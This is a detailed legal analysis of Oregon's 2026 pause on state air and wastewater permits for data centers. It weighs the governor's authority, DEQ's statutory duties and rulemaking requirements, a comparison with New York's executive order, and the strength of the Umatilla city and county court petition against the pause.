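The difficulty is showing that there is an emergency. The statute defines one as a human-created or natural event or circumstance that causes or threatens widespread loss of life, injury, human suffering or financial loss. Its examples include fires, floods, contamination and utility emergencies. Advocates could point to the nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin's groundwater, or to the emissions from thousands of diesel generators in a long blackout. Opponents would answer that the industry has been growing in Oregon for two decades, that each data center went through permitting,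 and that Kotek planned to address them through ordinary legislation the following year.

The definition is broader than it looks, and governors have used it for slow-moving problems. Kotek declared a state of emergency over homelessness in January 2023. The Umatilla City Council used similar language to oppose the permit pause, declaring its own emergency over "the threat of widespread financial loss" from it. If lost tax revenue can be an emergency, a governor could make at least a colorable argument that contaminated water is one too.

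Oregon courts have also given governors considerable discretion once they declare an emergency. In *Elkhorn Baptist Church v. Brown* (2020), churches and other plaintiffs challenged Governor Kate Brown's COVID-19 restrictions, and a Baker County judge blocked the restrictions. The Oregon Supreme Court ordered the judge to lift the injunction. It held that the 28-day limit in a separate public health statute did not apply to orders Brown issued under chapter 401.

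A pandemic is very different from a building boom, so *Elkhorn* would not guarantee success. An emergency declaration also has checks that the letter lacks. The governor has to issue a public proclamation and end the emergency once the threat has passed, and the Legislature can end it at any time by joint resolution. Kotek has not publicly explained why she did not declare an emergency. Her office has consistently described the pause as ordinary administration, and it would have been difficult to also call it an emergency measure.

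### Why the local moratorium law doesn't apply

Oregon has a statute on development moratoriums, ORS 197.505 to 197.540, but it applies to local governments. It is the legal basis for the city and county pauses that Kotek endorsed in August.

The statute's definition of a moratorium would fit the permit pause well. It covers a pattern or practice of delaying or stopping the permits, authorizations or approvals needed for construction on land, but not denying a permit because a project breaks existing zoning or other laws. A city that did what Kotek did would have trouble claiming that it was only managing its workload.

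To adopt a moratorium, a city, county or special district must notify the state's land-use department at least 45 days before its final hearing, hold that hearing and adopt written findings that justify the moratorium. The justification can be an expected shortage of public facilities, such as water or sewer capacity. Otherwise, the local government must show a compelling need. For land in or near a city, that includes showing that existing rules are inadequate to prevent irrevocable public harm.

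A moratorium based on compelling need can last up to 120 days. The local government can extend it by up to six months at a time if it holds another hearing and finds that the problem still exists and that it is making reasonable progress on a solution. People whose interests are substantially affected can challenge the moratorium before the state's Land Use Board of Appeals.

Hillsboro set its data center moratorium at 120 days. Hood River officials renewed their pause when it came up in the fall, according to Walker's *Data center pause renewed* (2026).

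Kotek could not have used this statute, because it gives powers to cities, counties and special districts and has no procedure for a governor or state agency. For the same reason, its limits do not directly bind her. The permit pause runs for 265 days from the date of the letter, more than twice as long as a first local moratorium based on compelling need. A city could reach the same length with an extension, but only after two hearings and two sets of findings.

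Lawyers could interpret this silence in light of the statute's findings, which recognize that local moratoriums can harm housing and economic development elsewhere in the state and make them a matter of statewide concern. On that reasoning, it would be strange if a governor could stop the same kind of construction across Oregon with less process than Hillsboro needs to stop it in one city. The counterargument is that the statute is about land use, while DEQ regulates pollution under separate laws with their own safeguards. Kotek's earlier statements are more consistent with the first argument. In August, her office contrasted the state's lack of authority with local governments' power to act.

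### How New York's order compares

Governor Kathy Hochul ordered New York's pause in July through a formal document, Executive Order No. 62. Under the order, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation must hold certain permit applications while the Department of Public Service studies the effects of data centers. New York's pause has a lot in common with Oregon's. For example, neither stops local governments from issuing their own approvals.

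| | New York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Numbered executive order, July 14, 2026 | Letter to DEQ's director, October 9, 2026 |
| Size threshold | 50 megawatts or more | None reported |
| Permits covered | Discretionary state environmental permits | Air and wastewater permits |
| Exemptions | Several, including facilities used mainly for research or medical care | None reported |
| End | When the state completes an environmental review | July 1, 2027 |
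| Applications far along in the process | Exempt if complete before the order | Stopped at public comment |

As the last row shows, New York's order exempts completed applications, but Oregon's does not. According to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026), the New York order holds back only applications that the department had not deemed complete when Hochul issued it.

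New York also tied its pause to a legal process. Under the State Environmental Quality Review Act, the Department of Public Service must prepare a generic environmental impact statement, a broad study of a whole type of development. The study must cover energy demand, water use and quality, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities. The act generally requires state agencies to consider a project's environmental effects before approving it, so making permits wait for a review is at least natural. Oregon has no equivalent general statute, and the policy advice and legislative session that Kotek's pause waits for are not steps in DEQ's permitting process.

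New York's pause could last much longer than Oregon's because Hochul set no deadline for the study, though the Department of Public Service must publish a related paper by February 12, 2027, on connecting large users to the grid. Kotek's end date is one of the stronger points in her favor, because a court is more likely to accept a short delay than an open-ended one.

The link to environmental review does not settle whether Hochul had the power to stop permits in the meantime. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) lists several unsettled questions, including the scope of that power, whether the order creates new regulatory requirements without formal rulemaking, and whether developers who have already invested heavily have acquired rights that the state must respect. Neither law firm identified a statute that expressly lets a New York governor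 suspend permit processing. In July, neither reported a lawsuit over the order, and Davis Wright Tremaine was unsure whether there would be one.

The New York Legislature had also passed its own moratorium bill, which was awaiting Hochul's decision when Greenberg Traurig wrote. Oregon's Legislature had not voted for a halt.

Even a ruling in Hochul's favor would be of limited use to Kotek. Hochul gave instructions to the commissioner of New York's Department of Environmental Conservation, whom the governor appoints with the Senate's consent and can dismiss at will. Feldon answers by statute to a five-member commission, and an Oregon judge would still have to decide how that affects Kotek's power to give the order.

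## May the environmental agency hold back permit decisions?

DEQ's permitting laws don't give it a general power to stop deciding applications from one industry. They also set no deadline for deciding most data center applications, which gives DEQ a reasonable defense against a claim that it is late. Its defense is weaker against a claim that it adopted a new policy without the steps Oregon law requires for a rule. No published ruling covers the pause, so both assessments are inferences from the statutes and earlier cases.

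### What DEQ owes an applicant for an air permit

*Chapter 468A — Air Quality* (Oregon Legislature, 2025) prohibits anyone from building, enlarging or operating an air pollution source that needs a permit without first getting one. Under section 468A.040, the permits "shall be issued as provided in ORS 468.065".

Applicants can argue that "shall" requires DEQ to issue a permit to anyone who qualifies. The state can answer that the wording only describes how DEQ issues permits, because section 468.065 is mostly about forms, fees and conditions. The state probably has the better reading of that wording. However, the section also bases permit fees partly on the cost of "issuing or denying the requested permit", which suggests that an applicant pays for DEQ to do one or the other. The section does not describe DEQ taking the application and fee and then withholding a decision.

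DEQ's power to deny a permit has limits too. Under section 468.070 of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468*, it may refuse one if it finds any of the following:

- a false statement in the application
- a failure to comply with the permit's conditions
- a violation of the environmental statutes
- a violation of the Environmental Quality Commission's rules, standards or orders.

All of these concern the particular applicant or project, and a coming legislative session is not on the list. The state could argue that the list is not exhaustive, but DEQ would still have to follow the procedure for a refusal, which requires the director's approval and allows the applicant to demand a formal hearing.

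The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 183 — Administrative Procedures Act; Review of Rules; Civil Penalties* (2025) also requires DEQ to give written reasons for denying an air or wastewater permit and to cite the criteria it applied. The requirement applies to permits for which an agency must "make determinations on a case-by-case basis for each applicant", which is hard to reconcile with a halt that ignores the differences between applicants.

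DEQ therefore needs a judge to see the pause as a delay rather than a refusal. It helps that the pause has an end date and that staff keep drafting permits up to the public comment stage. If a judge decided that DEQ was really refusing permits, the agency would have neither a listed ground for refusal nor the required paperwork.

The strongest wording for applicants is in section 468A.055, which covers notices that companies file before building a new source of air pollution or significantly enlarging an old one. If the commission determines that the construction complies with the law, "it shall enter an order approving such construction". If the construction does not comply, the commission must prohibit it. The commission can delegate these decisions to DEQ's director, who must also approve or prohibit the construction based on whether it complies.

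This section also allows construction to proceed if there is no order within 60 days after the company submits its plans, unless federal law prohibits it. In most cases, this does not let a company avoid the pause, because section 468A.060 says that approval does not excuse the builder from other laws, and the permit requirement is one of them.

A change that fits within a campus's existing permit might be an exception. The notice could then be the only approval the company needs, so it could start work if DEQ doesn't respond within 60 days. This reading is untested, and DEQ can restart the 60-day period by asking for corrections or more information.

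### Wastewater permits give DEQ more room

The wording for wastewater permits is looser. Section 468B.050 of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 468B — Water Quality* (2025) prohibits discharging industrial waste into the state's waters without a permit and provides that DEQ "may issue" individual, general or watershed permits.

The state would stress the word "may" in the water statute, especially since the air statute uses "shall". Applicants would answer that "may" only lets DEQ choose among the three forms. Neither reading gives DEQ a deadline. The grammar slightly favors the applicants, but a judge could reasonably find that DEQ has more discretion over water permits than air permits.

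The state also has a better policy argument on water. Section 468B.020 requires DEQ to take the action necessary to prevent new pollution and reduce existing pollution. Another section calls for reading the water laws liberally to serve their purposes. DEQ could argue that waiting for better rules is a way to prevent pollution in the Lower Umatilla Basin, where the groundwater already contains nitrate.

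But section 468B.020 also describes how DEQ is to prevent pollution, by encouraging cooperation and requiring reasonable methods of control. DEQ can do both in individual permits. Published accounts of the pause mention no finding that a particular data center's wastewater would cause pollution, or that permit conditions could not prevent it.

The Legislature has restricted water permits for one industry. Since 2023, section 468B.050 has barred general permits for new large confined animal feeding operations, such as big dairies, that spread their waste on land in a groundwater management area. Because lawmakers chose the industry, the place and the kind of permit, a judge could infer that such restrictions are for the Legislature to make. The state could reply that a pause of less than nine months is different from a permanent restriction.

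The pause should do less harm to cities that only want to renew their wastewater permits. Under the Administrative Procedures Act, if the holder of a renewable permit applies on time, the permit stays in force until the agency formally grants or denies the renewal, so a city's treatment plant can keep running. The same protection covers existing data centers, but it does not help a city that wants to change its permit to accept more wastewater from data centers.

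### The deadlines that exist

Under *OAR 340-216-0040*, DEQ has 15 days after receiving an air permit application to check whether it contains enough information. If something is missing, DEQ does not treat the application as complete until the company supplies it. The 15-day deadline applies only to this check, not to the decision on whether to issue the permit.

The Legislature has set deadlines for some other decisions under the same statutes. When a developer already has a state permit to drill a geothermal well, DEQ's director has 30 days to act on the related air and water permit applications. When the owner of a certified hydroelectric project proposes to change it, the director has 60 days to approve or deny a new water quality certification. Chapters 468, 468A and 468B contain no similar deadline for the kinds of permits that data centers need.

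That contrast helps DEQ, because it suggests that lawmakers set a deadline when they wanted one. But even without a deadline, an agency can't wait forever, because the Administrative Procedures Act lets a court step in when the agency has "unlawfully refused" to make a decision or "unreasonably delayed" one. If DEQ's own rules contained a firm date for deciding these permits, the applicants would have a stronger case, because an agency has to follow its rules until it changes them.

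Federal law sets firm deadlines only for major sources. Section 165(c) of the Clean Air Act gives a permitting agency one year from a complete application to grant or deny a construction permit for a major emitting facility. Section 503(c) gives it 18 months for a Title V operating permit. According to Loyd, none of Oregon's data centers is a major source, so neither deadline applies to them. The act also requires states to review the construction of smaller sources, but it sets no deadline for those decisions. The Clean Water Act has no general deadline for a state's decision on a new discharge permit.

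If DEQ received a complete application on October 9, 2026, the day Kotek sent her letter, these limits would compare with the 265-day pause as follows.

| Limit | Does it apply to Oregon data centers? | When it would run out | Compared with July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days to check an air permit application | Yes | October 24, 2026 | 250 days before |
| 60 days to rule on a construction notice | Yes, but approval does not replace a permit | December 8, 2026 | 205 days before |
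| One year to decide a major source's construction permit | No | October 9, 2027 | 100 days after |
| 18 months to decide a Title V permit | No | April 9, 2028 | 283 days after |
| Decision on a standard air permit or a wastewater permit | Yes | No fixed date in the statutes | Depends on what is reasonable |

Even if the one-year federal limit applied, DEQ would have 100 days after the pause to take public comments and decide. The state can fairly argue that the delay is not obviously too long for a data center, since Congress would allow the same delay for a pulp mill.

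The longer an application had already been waiting in October, the harder it is to defend delaying it another 265 days. If the federal limits applied, the one-year period would run out by the day the pause ends for any application that was complete by July 1, 2026, and the 18-month period would run out for any that was complete by January 1, 2026. Amazon's application for its Boardman project could fall into the first group, since DEQ had finished a draft permit by early September, but published accounts do not give the date the application was complete.

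### Is the delay reasonable?

DEQ's best argument is that it is often slow and has to choose what to work on. Teverbaugh (2025) told legislators in *Follow up on Questions asked November 17, 2025* that only 71% of operating permits for smaller air pollution sources and 45% of Title V permits were current in mid-September 2025. DEQ's target for both is 80%. Many companies besides data centers are waiting for DEQ to act.

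State law also implies that DEQ can set the order in which it processes permits. Under section 468.073, companies can pay DEQ to speed up their permits, but the agency may not change its "processing priorities or schedules" to try to get such a payment. Lawmakers would not have needed that restriction if DEQ had no power to set priorities. But the restriction also shows that they cared about why DEQ moves applicants up or down the queue.

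The comparison with the backlog helps DEQ less than it seems to, because permits that are not current are generally due for renewal. A company that applied for renewal on time can keep operating while it waits, but a company waiting for its first permit can't build.

The pause also reverses priorities that DEQ had presented to legislators less than a year earlier. Oregon DEQ's *Air Quality Permitting Improvement Initiatives* (2025) describes a new team of permit writers who would put new applications and complex modifications first. It also lists a permit template for data centers among the agency's tools for faster processing.

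A staff shortage could explain that change, but Kotek did not give it as a reason, and OPB's account of how DEQ applies the order makes it even less plausible. According to OPB, staff do most of the technical work and stop only when a draft is ready for the public. Any delay after that has little to do with how complicated the application is.

A federal case gives the state some support for delaying permit decisions on policy grounds. In 1977 the Carter administration asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, to end its proceedings on recycling plutonium as reactor fuel. The commission agreed and stopped work on the related license applications. A federal appeals court upheld the commission's decision in *Westinghouse Electric Corp. v. NRC* (1979).

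In both cases, a chief executive wanted a halt, and an agency with its own governing board stopped considering one kind of application. But the *Westinghouse* court interpreted a federal nuclear statute, so its decision does not bind an Oregon judge. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also took public comments before it decided and published its own reasons, and there is no sign that DEQ did either.

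A judge could find 265 days reasonable if DEQ gave a reason connected to its permitting work. The same delay is harder to defend if the only reason is that the Legislature might change the law. In any session, legislators might change a law that affects an applicant, and agencies normally apply the law in force.

### Is the halt a rule?

Even if DEQ has the power to delay permits, it may have needed to adopt the halt as a rule. The Administrative Procedures Act defines a rule broadly, as any directive, standard or other agency statement that applies generally and carries out or interprets the law, sets policy or describes the agency's procedures. Unless an exception applies, a rule is invalid if the agency did not substantially follow the act's public notice and comment steps. A rule also has no effect until the agency files it with the secretary of state.

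The leading case is *Oregon-Columbia Chapter AGC v. ODOT (S071452)*, decided in 2025. The Oregon Department of Transportation (ODOT) had signed an agreement with labor unions that set contract terms for certain highway projects, including wages, apprentices and health insurance. ODOT did not go through notice and comment first. A contractors' association sued, and the Oregon Supreme Court voted four to three to declare the agreement an invalid rule, with Bushong (2025) writing for the majority.

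ODOT had argued that the agreement was not general because it applied to only eight projects. The majority disagreed because the agreement would also apply to any project the department later added to the program. Bushong relied on a 2001 case about the cleanup of uranium mines. The challengers in that case had argued that a regulation affected only one active site, but the court held that the regulation was still general because it would apply to any similar site in the future.

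The pause easily meets that test because it covers every new or expanding data center in the state, including projects nobody has proposed yet. If DEQ had held back one company's permit because of a problem at one site, it would have made an individual decision, which does not normally need a rule.

The majority also described the definition of a rule as self-executing, meaning that an agency action that meets the definition is a rule even if the agency did not intend to make one. DEQ therefore can't avoid the requirement by calling the halt workload management. The court separated this question from whether a statute orders an agency to make rules on a subject. Umatilla's lawyers would only have to show that the halt fits the definition, not that a law tells DEQ to write rules about pauses.

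The court did not decide the scope of the act's exceptions because ODOT did not claim any. The majority stressed that ODOT had committed itself to using the terms in every contract under the program, and it left open whether a template the agency could depart from would be a rule.

DEQ could try to use that opening by showing that Feldon can still approve a data center permit when there is good reason to. Nothing published about the pause suggests that she can, and DEQ's spokesperson described a single practice for all of these permits.

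The vote was 4–3, but the dissent's reasoning would not help DEQ much even if the court later adopted it. Justice Masih, writing for the three dissenters, relied on the special status of public contracting and on a statute that let ODOT act through a rule or another "administrative measure". Pollution permits are not public contracts, and DEQ's permitting statutes do not offer that choice.

### DEQ's best precedent

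DEQ won a similar dispute two years earlier, in *PNW Metal Recycling v. DEQ* (2023). The agency had long told scrap metal recyclers that they did not need a solid waste permit, but then changed its reading of the statute and notified them that they did. The recyclers argued that this was a new rule. The Oregon Supreme Court held that DEQ's decision about what the statute meant "is not, itself, a rule", but added that a general statement expressing the decision could be one.

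The state could use that distinction to argue that DEQ has made a decision about its work and has issued no statement for a court to strike down. DEQ has not published a policy on data center permits, and no news account mentions a written instruction from Feldon to her staff. The only known document is Kotek's letter, which did not come from DEQ.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, *PNW Metal Recycling* was about interpreting a statute, and neither Kotek nor DEQ claims that current law bars permits for data centers. Bushong distinguished the case on this ground, because ODOT's agreement set policy rather than interpreting a law. Second, DEQ treats Kotek's letter as a general instruction and has explained to the press how staff apply it. If the letter was a directive when she sent it, it is hard to see why it stopped being one when the agency began to follow it.

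The pause therefore looks more like the highway agreement than the change in scrap metal permits. The result is not certain, though. Anyone who argues that the halt is a rule will have to identify exactly which DEQ statement is the rule, which is harder when the practice is unwritten.

### The exceptions for internal documents

DEQ often guides its staff through what it calls internal management directives. Teverbaugh told legislators about a September 2025 directive explaining which facilities count as "existing" under Cleaner Air Oregon and so face less stringent requirements than new ones. The state could cite this as evidence that DEQ routinely issues directives, without adopting a rule, on matters that affect companies a great deal.

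But the Legislature had already distinguished between new and existing facilities, and the directive told staff how to apply that distinction consistently. The pause, unlike the permitting statutes, treats data centers differently from every other applicant. The exception in the Administrative Procedures Act also does not cover directives that substantially affect the public, and the pause does so by stopping construction until lawmakers can act. DEQ has issued other directives, but that does not prove that all of them were lawful.

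The act separately exempts "intra-agency memoranda", without any condition about the public. If Feldon put the halt in a memo to her staff, the state could argue that the memo fits the literal wording of this exception. A judge would probably resist that reading, because it would let any agency avoid notice and comment by putting its policies in memos, and the condition on internal management directives would then have little effect. Kotek's letter does not qualify because it came from outside the agency.

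Section 468B.050 lets DEQ include statements of general applicability in a general wastewater permit issued by order, despite the usual definition of a rule. The permitting statutes contain no similar exemption for a halt on permits, though the Legislature could have written one.

### How DEQ could have adopted the halt properly

An ordinary rule would have taken at least seven weeks. The agency must notify certain legislators 49 days before a rule takes effect and publish a notice 21 days before. With the notice, the agency must cite its legal authority, explain why the rule is needed and estimate its cost to businesses and local governments. The public can comment, and chapter 468 requires a hearing on the commission's rules. Any interested person can ask for a postponement of 21 to 90 days.

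If the commission had given notice on October 9, the rule could have taken effect on November 27, or on February 25, 2027 after the longest postponement. In practice, both dates would have been later, because drafting the rule and estimating its cost would have taken more time.

A temporary rule is much faster. An agency can adopt one without notice or a hearing if it finds, for specific reasons it must state, that failing to act promptly would seriously prejudice the public interest or the parties concerned. DEQ would have had to explain what serious harm would follow if it kept issuing permits under its existing standards. Kotek's letter apparently contains no such explanation.

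A temporary rule can last no more than 180 days. One that took effect on October 9 would have expired around April 7, 2027, 85 days before the end of the pause. The commission could have covered those days by adopting the same halt through the ordinary procedure before the temporary rule expired. The 180-day limit is a problem for the state because DEQ, without following any procedure, has imposed a longer halt than the Legislature allows even after a formal finding of urgency.

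Even if the agency had adopted a rule, a court could have struck it down for exceeding the agency's statutory authority. Section 468A.025 directs the commission to adopt pollution control rules for a particular type of source or area when they are necessary to address the "cumulative impact of sources on air quality". That would support stricter standards for large groups of diesel generators, such as those around Boardman and Umatilla, but it is less clear that it would support refusing to decide applications at all. A ruling that DEQ skipped the required steps would therefore not settle whether the commission could order a pause after following them.

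The commission could still act. A temporary rule that took effect on or after January 2, 2027 could last until July 1, when the pause is due to end. As of December 6, no published account of the pause had mentioned DEQ or the commission starting either procedure.

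## What does the Umatilla court petition ask for, and how strong is it?

The City of Umatilla and Umatilla County want a circuit court judge to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits. They have a credible argument that DEQ can't refuse to decide applications just because Kotek told it to wait. Their practical position is weaker because they may not be the ones waiting for a permit, DEQ is still drafting permits, and the pause could end before the courts finish the case. Even if they win, the judge will probably only order DEQ to decide sooner, not to approve any permits.

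### The filing

The two governments filed the petition on November 11, 2026, 33 days after Kotek sent her letter. City councilors had raised the possibility of legal action in October, when they declared an emergency over the pause.

OPB's report on the filing does not identify the respondents, the county where the petitioners filed or the statute they used. DEQ is almost certainly a respondent, since the order the petitioners want would be addressed to the department. Feldon or Kotek may also be a respondent. If the petitioners followed the usual procedure for challenging a state agency, they could have filed in either Marion County, which includes Salem, or their own county.

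A DEQ spokesperson declined to comment on the petition. As of December 6, no news outlet had reported a response from the state, a hearing or a ruling.

OPB's coverage of the petition mentions no separate suit by Amazon or a trade group. When the pause became public, Shannon Kellogg, a vice president at Amazon Web Services, criticized the lack of "meaningful stakeholder engagement" and said the company would keep advocating for policies it supports. Kellogg did not threaten a lawsuit in the statement OPB published.

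In June, the land-use group 1000 Friends of Oregon challenged tax breaks for Hillsboro data centers in court, according to OPB's *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (2026). The group argued that developers were getting tens of millions of dollars a year without oversight from elected officials. A ruling in that earlier case would not decide whether DEQ can hold back permits.

### The argument

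Attorneys for the city and county first argue that Kotek did not amend, suspend or repeal any DEQ rule. The state will have trouble disputing this, because a letter from the governor does not change a rule, and there is no report of the Environmental Quality Commission changing one.

The petitioners then argue that DEQ must keep considering each application on its merits. The letter did not change whether a project met the requirements. Their argument is weaker against a delay, because a rule can set the criteria for judging an application without setting a deadline, and the statutes set no deadline for deciding most data center permits.

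The attorneys call the order a "categorical suspension" and say Kotek overstepped her authority. The order is clearly categorical, but her authority to issue it is much less settled.

The city and county could win without settling that question, because the case depends more on DEQ's duties than on the governor's powers. If DEQ has a legal duty to decide, the governor's letter would not excuse it. But if the law lets DEQ choose when to decide, a ruling against Kotek might achieve little, because Feldon could impose the same pause on her own authority. She would have to defend it with her own reasons and might have to adopt it as a rule.

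### The $1.2 billion claim

According to the petition, the pause "threatens to drive away more than $1.2 billion in additional private investment". The city and county say they are negotiating for this investment and that it cannot go ahead while permits are frozen.

OPB's report does not break the $1.2 billion down by project. Some of these deals might have failed anyway, and others may survive a delay of less than nine months. The total is also what private companies might spend, not what the two governments would receive. In October, the city estimated its own losses at $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements. These figures may be more useful in court because they describe harm to the city itself.

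Non-disclosure agreements could complicate proving the larger figure. Oregon Rural Action found through public records requests that the city, the county and seven other local governments had signed such agreements with Amazon. The agreements renew every three years and stay in effect for five years after a party ends them. If Amazon is behind some of the $1.2 billion, the attorneys may need its consent, or a judge's order protecting the information, before they can show the details.

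### What a court could order

Oregon law offers three main ways to challenge the pause.

| Remedy | Court | What the challenger must show | What the court can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandamus, ORS chapter 34 | Usually circuit court | A duty that the law requires the official to perform, and no other adequate remedy | Order the official to perform it |
| Order compelling agency action, ORS 183.490 | Circuit court | An unlawful refusal to act or decide, or an unreasonable delay | Order the agency to act or decide |
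| Review of a rule, ORS 183.400 | Court of Appeals | That the halt is a rule, and an invalid one | Declare the rule invalid |

The reported request best fits an order compelling agency action under ORS 183.490. A group of Oregonians used this law against the state Employment Department during the pandemic in the *Petition to Compel Agency Action* (2020).

A leading case on this law, *Bay River, Inc. v. Environmental Quality Com'n* (Oregon Court of Appeals, 1976), also involved DEQ. A developer planning houses in Lincoln County needed DEQ's approval for their sewage systems. DEQ refused, and the developer asked the agency for a hearing but sued before it took place. A circuit judge ruled that the developer could install the systems and barred DEQ from imposing stricter standards than the developer had proposed.

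The appeals court threw out that ruling. It agreed that circuit courts can hear claims of unreasonable delay, since these often depend on disputed facts. But a judge who finds such a delay can only order the agency "to proceed with greater alacrity", and cannot make the technical decision for it. If that limit applies here, the Umatilla judge could order DEQ to open public comment on a finished draft and then decide on the permit. The judge could not issue the permit, and DEQ could still deny it for a lawful reason.

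Mandamus would lead to much the same result. A court can use it to make an official exercise judgment, but not to dictate what the official decides. It is also unavailable when the challenger has another "plain, speedy and adequate remedy", and the state could argue that ORS 183.490 provides one. Mandamus may therefore be most useful as a backup.

The strongest legal argument may be that the halt is an invalid rule, because it looks like a general policy that DEQ never formally adopted. The Court of Appeals can strike down a rule if the agency skipped the required procedure or exceeded its authority. "Any person" can bring such a challenge, and the statute defines "person" to include local governments. In *Kellas v. Department of Corrections* (2006), the Oregon Supreme Court held that the Legislature could allow people with no personal stake in the result to bring these cases.

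The city and county did not file in that court, however, and they cannot easily avoid the problem by asking a circuit judge for a general declaration that the halt is invalid. In *Hayes Oyster Co. v. Dept. of Agriculture* (2024), an oyster company sought such a declaration about the state's rules on farm pollution in Tillamook Bay. The Oregon Court of Appeals held that the Administrative Procedures Act provides the only ways to challenge an agency's rules or make it act, but it revived the company's separate claim under ORS 183.490. The city and county could still file a rule challenge in the Court of Appeals alongside their present case.

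The petitioners would probably have more trouble treating the halt as an agency order and asking the circuit court to overturn it. Courts generally review only final orders, and *Hayes* confirms that an order is not final if the agency can still consider the matter, which DEQ plans to do in July. Such a challenge must also be filed within 60 days. The deadline would be December 8, 2026, if counted from the date of Kotek's letter, so the November petition was on time, and any other challenger would have to file by then.

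There are exceptions for an agency that proceeds "without probable cause" and for a party facing "substantial and irreparable harm". The $1.2 billion claim could support the second exception if the attorneys can prove it. The first looks harder to meet. A case note in OregonLaws' *Judicial review of agency orders* summarizes a 1994 ruling that an agency has probable cause when it enforces an order, even an erroneous one. The state could argue that the same reasoning protects DEQ when it follows the governor's order.

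### Are the city and county the right challengers?

The state could make the obvious objection that the pause doesn't harm either Umatilla government, since companies apply for the air permits and neither government is known to be waiting for one. ORS 183.490 refers to the kind of petition described in the Oregon Legislature's *Section 183.484*, in which challengers must explain how the agency has "adversely affected or aggrieved" them.

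The Oregon Supreme Court defined "aggrieved" in a 1991 case that People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals brought over research at the University of Oregon. A challenger must show one of three things: a direct injury to a substantial interest, an interest that the Legislature expressly wanted the agency to consider, or a personal stake strong enough to make the dispute real. The animal rights group did not qualify. The city and county have a better claim because they expect to lose money. But the state can argue that their loss is indirect, because they miss out on revenue only after DEQ delays a company's permit and the company then delays building.

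The city may also have a more direct interest. It appears to hold an NPDES wastewater permit, number 101059, which is the subject of Oregon DEQ's *Warning Letter with Opportunity to Correct* (2026). If Umatilla has asked DEQ to change that permit for data centers, Kotek's order stopped the city's request, and the objection largely no longer applies. OPB's report does not mention such a request. The county would still have to rely on its financial losses, though one petitioner with standing is usually enough for a case to continue.

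Amazon would find this point much easier to argue because its air permit for the Boardman project had already reached public comment. A developer with a stalled application could strengthen the Umatilla case considerably by joining it.

The county's commission chair, Dan Dorran, sits on the committee whose advice Kotek is waiting for. "I live the reality of data centers and what they mean to the community," Dorran said in January, after Kotek named the committee, according to Elkhorn Media Group's *Hermiston's Dan Dorran named to Oregon data centers task force* (2026).

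Dorran's membership should not affect the county's right to sue. An advisory committee does not run DEQ, and joining one does not mean accepting whatever the governor does while it works. The state could point out that the county had a say in the process, but the county could answer that, two months before Kotek stopped the permits, the committee had decided not to recommend a statewide moratorium.

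### Does DEQ have discretion over timing?

The state's best defense is probably that the law lets DEQ decide how quickly to work. The Corvallis Advocate reported that Oregon Rural Action, which supports the pause, has said the final decision on approving Amazon's Boardman permit is up to Feldon. But discretion to approve or deny a permit does not necessarily include discretion to leave it undecided.

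The city and county would have trouble arguing delay because the pause was only 33 days old when they filed. Their stronger argument would be that DEQ is refusing to decide. DEQ has said that its staff stop work on every data center permit at the same point, and Kotek has set the date when they can resume, so a judge could see the refusal without waiting until July.

In July 2026, Oregon's own attorney general, Dan Rayfield, and 18 other attorneys general opposed a similar freeze. They argued that the US Defense Department had unlawfully stopped routine reviews of onshore wind projects, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Intervenes to Protect Onshore Wind Energy Projects* (2026). A federal judge in Oregon halted that freeze, according to Law360's *Ore. Judge Says DOD Wind Project Blockage Was Unlawful*.

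The comparison is embarrassing for the state, whose Department of Justice normally defends agencies such as DEQ, but it is less useful as a precedent. The judge found that the wind groups were likely to prove that the Defense Department had missed its review deadlines, and the Umatilla attorneys can cite no such deadline for most data center permits. The wind case also arose under federal law.

### Has DEQ stopped work at all?

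The city and county want DEQ to resume processing applications, but DEQ staff are still drafting permits. The state could therefore argue that a judge has nothing to order yet, at least for projects that have not reached public comment.

This could be a serious problem for the petition. The two projects in the city of Umatilla that had started permitting were only partway through when Megaw described them. The one project that the pause has very likely stopped at public comment is in Boardman, in neighboring Morrow County. Unless the attorneys can identify a stalled permit in their own area, the state can argue that they sued too early.

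In October, Umatilla's city manager, David Stockdale, offered an answer to that kind of objection in a report to the council. The city "should not be required to wait until investments are abandoned", he wrote, according to OPB. A developer deciding whether to sign a contract has to consider when it could get a permit, and the pause affects that date long before DEQ finishes a draft.

The wording of *ORS 183.490* also helps the city and county. When the Court of Appeals decided *Bay River* in 1976, the law covered only an agency's failure to "act". The Legislature amended it in 1979, and it now also covers failure to "make a decision". DEQ acts when it drafts a permit, but it does not make a decision until it grants or denies one.

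*Hayes* also gives them some support. In that case, an oyster company argued that the Department of Agriculture had unlawfully failed to adopt a specific rule the company wanted. The department said it already had a plan and rules to deal with farm pollution in the area, but the Oregon Court of Appeals let the claim proceed at that early stage. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the company would get its rule.

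The state has also argued that ORS 183.490 applies only when an agency fails to act, not when it acts unlawfully. The Division of State Lands made that argument in a dispute over state land leases that reached the Oregon Court of Appeals (1997). DEQ could likewise describe the pause as an action rather than a failure to act. But that would fit poorly with its account of a permitting program that is still running, and it would raise the question of whether DEQ had adopted a rule.

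### Could the pause end first?

The city and county filed 232 days before the pause is due to end on July 1, 2027. A circuit judge could rule in that time, especially if the parties do not dispute the facts. An appeal might take much longer. The appeals court ruled seven weeks after hearing arguments in *Bay River*, but took more than 16 months in *Hayes*, which began in 2019.

If DEQ resumes its decisions in July, the state will probably argue that the case is moot, meaning a ruling would no longer have any practical effect. The Legislature could make the case moot sooner by passing a law that ends or replaces the pause.

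ORS 14.175 provides an exception for this situation. A court may still rule on whether a public body acted lawfully if the challenger had standing at the start, the conduct could happen again, and similar disputes are likely to end before courts can review them. The exception might well apply, because a governor could order another short pause. But even if the case outlasts the pause, the judge would still have to accept that the city or county had standing when they filed in November.

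A ruling under the exception would clarify the law for future governors and applicants, but developers would not get back the months they had already lost.

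## Who opposed the pause, who backed it, and did it matter in the election?

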